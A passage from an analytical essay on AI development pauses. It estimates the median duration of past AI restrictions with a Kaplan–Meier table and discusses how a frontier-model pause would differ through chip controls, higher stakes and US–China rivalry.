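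The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes Anthropic's decision to adopt a 14-day wait, rather than the 60 to 90 days it recommends, to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei defends the decision by arguing that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately working on its successor. The newspaper also reported that Anthropic used a separate delay to pretraining to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Results like this make waiting worthwhile, although it isn't clear from the total how many of the issues were serious.

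A federal law would probably last longer than a company's experiment, but much would depend on whether it overrode state laws. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas and companies still liable for harm caused by carelessness. Under that approach, a large state could keep stricter rules if Congress later weakened the federal ones. If federal law overrode state laws, a single vote in Congress could end the limit nationwide.

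### An estimate from seven restrictions

Arguments like these are consistent with a pause of almost any length, so one could look instead at the AI restrictions of the past four years. Seven of them have reasonably firm dates, and five of those have ended: the US order on Anthropic's Fable 5 after 18 days, Italy's block on ChatGPT after 29, South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek after 72, New York's first school block after 135 and Samsung's ban after 1,138.

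The other two cases count as ongoing. New York's new moratorium was 94 days old on 5 December 2026. Italy's order against DeepSeek had lasted at least 413 days by March 2026. If it was still in force on 5 December, it had lasted 674 days, but the median below is the same either way.

The Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each unended case for as long as somebody has observed it, gives these results:

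| Day | What happened | Cases remaining just before | Estimated share still in force afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | The US order on Fable 5 ended | 7 | 86% |
| 29 | Italy's block on ChatGPT ended | 6 | 71% |
| 72 | South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek ended | 5 | 57% |
| 94 | New York's 2026 moratorium dropped out, unended | 4 | 57% |
| 135 | New York's 2023 block ended | 3 | 38% |
| 413 | Italy's DeepSeek order dropped out, unended | 2 | 38% |
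| 1,138 | Samsung's ban ended | 1 | 0% |

The share of bans still in force first falls below half on day 135, which is the estimated median duration. Leaving out the two bans that have not ended would have given 72 days, and treating them as ended would have given 94. Counting them as ongoing therefore nearly doubles the estimate based on reversed bans alone.

But the 135-day median is very uncertain. Its standard 95% interval runs from 29 days to at least 1,138 days, or more than three years. Without New York's 2023 block, the estimated share would stay at exactly 50% from day 72 to day 1,138, so the median could be anywhere in that range.

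Adding cases changes the median just as easily. It would fall to 72 days if the list included Indonesia's and Malaysia's short blocks on Grok, and rise to about a year and a half if it included the four banks that took between 18 and about 33 months to give their staff wide access to AI. The only obvious reason to include Samsung but not the banks is that the banks' dates are less exact, and even Samsung's date is debatable.

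The final 0% is also misleading. The estimate reached zero because the longest case under observation ended, which does not show that every restriction ends within 1,138 days. It would have stayed above zero if DeepSeek's order in Italy had been older than Samsung's ban.

More cases like these seven would narrow the interval, but even a perfect estimate from them would leave the length of a pause unknown, because none of the seven stopped anyone from training a model. They include two school rules, a company's policy for its staff, three actions by privacy regulators and one export order. Only the export order restricted a frontier model in 2026, and it lasted 18 days. Kaplan–Meier also corrects for cases that had not ended by assuming they would end at about the same rate as the others. That assumption is doubtful here, since DeepSeek's order remained in force precisely because the company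 refused to do what had ended the order against OpenAI.

### How a frontier pause would differ

Governments could monitor a pause more closely than a school or office ban, because only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, while New York has to watch hundreds of thousands of students. Closer monitoring would raise s and lower E. But with so few companies, each has a lot to gain from ending the pause and can afford to lobby for it, and if just one breaks the agreement, the others may feel they have to follow.

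Training also needs many advanced chips, which are much easier to control than a website. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Schools had no comparable control over ChatGPT. But controlling chips would become less effective during a long pause. Alexander expected better training methods and hardware to let people train a powerful model on a laptop, perhaps decades from now. Governments would then have to restrict ordinary computers or give up on the pause.

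The stakes of a frontier AI pause are higher on both sides of the formula. Samsung feared losing some source code, while people who want a pause fear disasters that could kill millions or worse. Opponents expect AI to cure diseases and make everyone much richer. If L and B both grew a hundredfold, the balance between them would hardly change, but people would fight much harder over it. Small disagreements about p would also matter more. With L at 100,000, raising p from 1% to 2% adds 1,000 to the expected loss, so two honest experts could easily reach opposite conclusions about whether to end the pause.

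A government that pauses frontier AI may fear that another country will gain a lasting military advantage. Amodei gives this as his first reason for opposing a pause, writing that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Rivalry between countries played no comparable part in the earlier bans. If Los Angeles had allowed chatbots while New York banned them, New York's students might have fallen a little behind.

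He does not think the fear rules out going more slowly. According to Mowshowitz, he believes the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Export controls on chips are one of them, since they slow a rival that has not agreed to stop. But Alexander expected China's own chips to be good enough eventually, so a pause that relied on export controls would end at a time nobody could know in advance. For a longer pause, the United States would need China's agreement and a way to verify its compliance.
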